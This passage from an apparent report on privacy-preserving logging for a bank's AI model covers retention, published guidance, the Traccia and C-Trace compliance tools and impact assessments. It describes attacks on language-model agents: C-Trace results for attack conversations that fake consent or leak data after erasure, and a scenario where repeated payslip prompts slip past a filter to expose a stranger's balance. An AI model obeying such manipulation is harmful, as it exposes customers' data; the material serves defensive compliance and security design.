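The bank would keep the credit variant's events for seven months because the AI Act will require at least six. A 180-day setting would be too short, since the six months from 1 March to 1 September last 184 days. Each month's token key must last as long as the events it covers. For the general assistant, the bank would therefore destroy the March key on 29 June, when the last March entry expires.

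Each entry stores its own expiry date so that a later policy change can't silently extend how long old records are kept. Only the deletion program and the owner of an evidence hold can change the date, and the system records every change.

### Published guidance

None of the three main guidance documents on these risks provides a ready-made log design. Barberá, whose report does not represent the EDPB's official position, advises deployers to monitor and log users' queries to detect unusual patterns. For a customer chatbot, she also recommends minimising logs of calls to the model, or anonymising them and restricting access. The design follows both pieces of advice by logging every check but storing little text. She also recommends limited retention and automatic deletion, but does not specify how many days to keep records or which fields to include.

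The EDPS guidance does not bind the bank, because it was written for EU institutions, which follow a separate data protection regulation. It recommends logging calls to AI services and analysing them in near real time. Its section on data minimisation deals with training data and does not include live operation among the stages where it applies the risk of indiscriminate collection. A reader could therefore follow the logging advice without finding guidance on how much to log. The sections on minimisation, security and individual rights contain no retention period or list of fields to log.

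The third document, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), comes from outside the EU. It interprets Convention 108+, an international data protection treaty, for systems built on language models. It includes usage logs and telemetry among the data often linked directly to identifiable users, which supports treating even an entry without text as personal data. It also notes that responsibility for erasure is hard to assign when several companies hold copies. The May 2026 draft leaves decisions about retaining and deleting operational logs to the organisations involved and does not list the fields those logs should contain.

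OpenTelemetry's draft format is more specific about content, which it leaves out by default. It advises storing sensitive text elsewhere and logging a reference, and the text pointer follows that advice. But the format can't control how long the external store keeps the text or who may open it, so a bank could follow the format and still keep every prompt for years.

### Traccia: compliance records from telemetry

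*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that turns OpenTelemetry records into evidence for the AI Act. The software intercepts each model or tool call and records its duration, model and token count. It labels the record with the relevant articles of the Act, such as Article 12 for logging. It also looks for signs that a guardrail ran, and alerts developers when it finds none for a model call.

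Their example is a loan approval assistant, much like the bank's credit variant. One guardrail blocks suspected prompt injection before the model receives the request. Another looks for personal data and replaces an email address with a placeholder. After the model answers, the software adds hashes of the input and output so an auditor can detect later changes to the text. An employee reviews the result, and the platform exports the evidence as a file with its own hash.

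Traccia keeps the compliance records in a separate database, so they remain when the platform deletes the detailed traces. The bank's design similarly separates events from text. However, how long Traccia keeps the traces depends on the billing plan, whereas the GDPR requires it to depend on the purpose of the processing.

The hashes should be keyed. Otherwise, someone with access to the log could hash likely messages, such as "Please freeze my card", and look for matches, even after the bank had deleted the text. The redaction relies on patterns, so it will miss most names.

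The evidence for Traccia is thin. Naik and colleagues describe one example and compare their platform's features with those of eight others, but they do not measure how many attacks it detects or how much personal data it misses. They describe the current system as mostly observing and alerting. Active blocking by policy and support for the GDPR are still planned. Traccia shows that software can produce much of an AI Act event log automatically, but the bank would have to add the limits on what the log contains.

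### C-Trace: checking actions against the GDPR

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a checker that can stop an agent before it breaks certain GDPR rules. C-Trace treats a conversation as a sequence of events, such as messages, tool calls, consents and erasure requests. For each event, it records the categories of data involved and the purpose of using them. It checks four rules: consent must come before processing that depends on it, every purpose must be on a declared list, a tool may receive only necessary data, and the agent may not disclose someone's data after they have asked for erasure.

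The rule on necessary data is a simple comparison of sets:

categories in the tool call ⊆ categories necessary for its purposes

For the bank's card tool, the right-hand side might contain only the customer and card numbers. If the agent also passed on the customer's remark about depression, C-Trace could either remove the remark and check the call again, or block the call. The bank could apply the same rule to its logging service, so a programming error can't put a full message in the event log.

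Kahani and colleagues tested four agents based on GPT-4o mini, including one for opening bank accounts. They ran 400 attack conversations against each agent, half of them based on prompts from published attack collections. The table gives the results for the banking agent, with Presidio, the personal data detector, for comparison. The last two columns count only attempts that would otherwise have broken a rule.

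| Attack | Success without protection | Success with Presidio | C-Trace, all data recognised | C-Trace, 10% of data categories missed | C-Trace, 50% missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims consent that nobody gave | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 53% |
| Uses data for an undeclared purpose | 58% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Collects unnecessary data | 42% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 45% |
| Discloses data after an erasure request | 48% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

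Presidio stopped the collection of unnecessary data but did almost nothing against the other attacks, because it examined each message or tool call alone and couldn't check whether a customer had consented earlier. C-Trace's zeros with perfect recognition show only that the rules work when the software labels every item correctly, which real detectors don't do. With 10% errors, up to 12% of violations got through across the four agents, and C-Trace wrongly flagged up to 16% of harmless conversations.

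The rules themselves added a median of only 1.8 microseconds per event. In a real system, most of the work would be recognising the data. Kahani and colleagues used simple patterns for this and recommend blocking when the category is unclear. For the bank, that could mean refusing a legitimate request to freeze a card, so holding the request for an employee to review may be safer.

C-Trace also writes an append-only audit log, which includes blocked events. The erasure rule applies only to what the agent discloses, so a customer's data could remain in the log after C-Trace had stopped the agent from mentioning it. The bank can avoid this by starting a new log file each day and deleting each file when it expires.

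### Reconstructing an attack

Suppose the person with the payslip tries three versions within 20 minutes. The filter blocks the first two and allows the third, and the assistant reads a stranger's balance. The log shows the order of events, the account token, the software versions and the two blocked texts. The third entry has no pointer because the filter didn't flag that attempt.

The buffer can fill this gap if the logging service copies an account's recent messages to the encrypted store after two flags on that account within 24 hours. If 1% of harmless messages are flagged by mistake and the errors are independent, a customer who sends ten harmless messages in a day has about a 0.4% chance of triggering this copy.

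The test also shows that the nine fields do not record whose balance the tool opened in conversation 5520. Entries for tool calls therefore need the tool's name and a token for the account it accessed. After a leak, the key service can compute the token for every account at the bank and find the matches within seconds, without showing analysts a list of names.

Even with this addition, the bank cannot reconstruct the attack if the first attempt succeeds and nobody notices for three weeks. It can identify the affected account and correct the damage, but the attack's wording is gone. Even when the bank has the wording, it may be unable to repeat the attack, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the hosting company may have withdrawn the version in the log. The bank should run the attack many times and save the results while that version is still available.

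### Answering an access request

On 1 June 2027, a customer asks for her data. The events go back 90 days, to 3 March, so the key service computes four monthly tokens. A search returns her verdicts, score bands and actions, and the key service decrypts any flagged text from the last 30 days. The employee handling the request removes the reviewers' names and checks whether the text would reveal too much about other people. Older flagged messages appear only as verdicts, and the bank should explain that it has deleted their text.

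If the app lets customers scroll back through old chats, the bank holds that history as well as the log and has to include it too. If the bank keeps the history only for customers' convenience, it needs to assess whether security is a compatible purpose before the investigators in the previous test use it.

The design works least well for people mentioned in someone else's messages. To find mentions of the customer's former husband, the bank would have to decrypt every flagged message, up to 16,350 of them, and search for his name. That search would expose more people than it helps. A program could do the search and show an employee only the matches, but it would miss nicknames and phrases like "my ex". An index of names would make the search easy, but the bank should avoid creating one.

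### Proving deletion

The bank needs a record to prove that it deleted a message, but that record mustn't preserve the deleted data. The deletion program can write a receipt with the random pointer, the tier, the expiry date and the time it destroyed the key, but no account token or text.

An auditor can then compare totals. If the filter flags 545 prompts a day, the logging service will have issued 32,700 pointers after 60 days. With a fixed 30-day retention period and no holds, the store should contain 16,350 texts, and there should be 16,350 receipts. A difference means the program missed some texts or deleted others early.

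Matching totals don't prove that no other copies exist. Barberá warns that data may remain in logs, backups and other companies' systems after a deletion request. Destroying a text's encryption key makes its backup copies unreadable only if no backup contains the key. The bank can test this by planting invented messages, waiting for them to expire, restoring an old backup and trying to read them.

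The test fails outside the bank's own systems. A vendor can confirm deletion in writing, but the bank usually can't search the vendor's backups. The bank also can't prove that no employee took a screenshot, which is another reason to let only a few people open the text. The access log at least shows who opened it, so the log should be kept longer than the text, but it needs its own expiry date.

### The impact assessment

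Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. For this design, it should record at least:

- the purpose of each field, and why a less revealing version would not be enough
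- the reason for each retention period, including how long the bank usually takes to discover attacks
- the alternatives the bank rejected, such as a six-month archive of all prompts, and how many missed attacks it accepts as a result
- the measured error rates of the filter and the redaction software, by language and by group of customers where possible
- every company that receives text, and how long it keeps it
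- the results of the three tests above, including the failures

The bank also has to decide beforehand which risks it will accept. In Barberá's example, a kitchen equipment company assesses a customer chatbot and requires the risk of re-identification to stay below 1%. Redacted bank messages would probably fail that test by a wide margin, so the bank also has to restrict access to them and delete them early.

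All eight privacy risks in that example start at "high". After the company adds safeguards, they fall only to "medium", which the company still considers too high. The Council of Europe likewise stresses that an assessment can end with a decision not to start the processing. If the bank's remaining risk is still high, Article 36 of the GDPR requires it to consult the data protection authority before it switches on the log.

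For the credit variant, the AI Act will also require a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to Barberá, it has to cover how and how often the bank uses the system, whom it affects, the specific risks of harm and how humans will oversee it. The bank can reuse parts of the data protection assessment, but it has to consider harms such as discrimination, for example if the filter stops applications from people writing in a second language more often than it stops other applications.

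The bank should review the data protection assessment whenever it adds a tool, a filter category or a vendor. For example, a tool that makes payments would add recipients' names and the reasons for payments to the messages the filter processes, and some of this information would end up in the flagged text.
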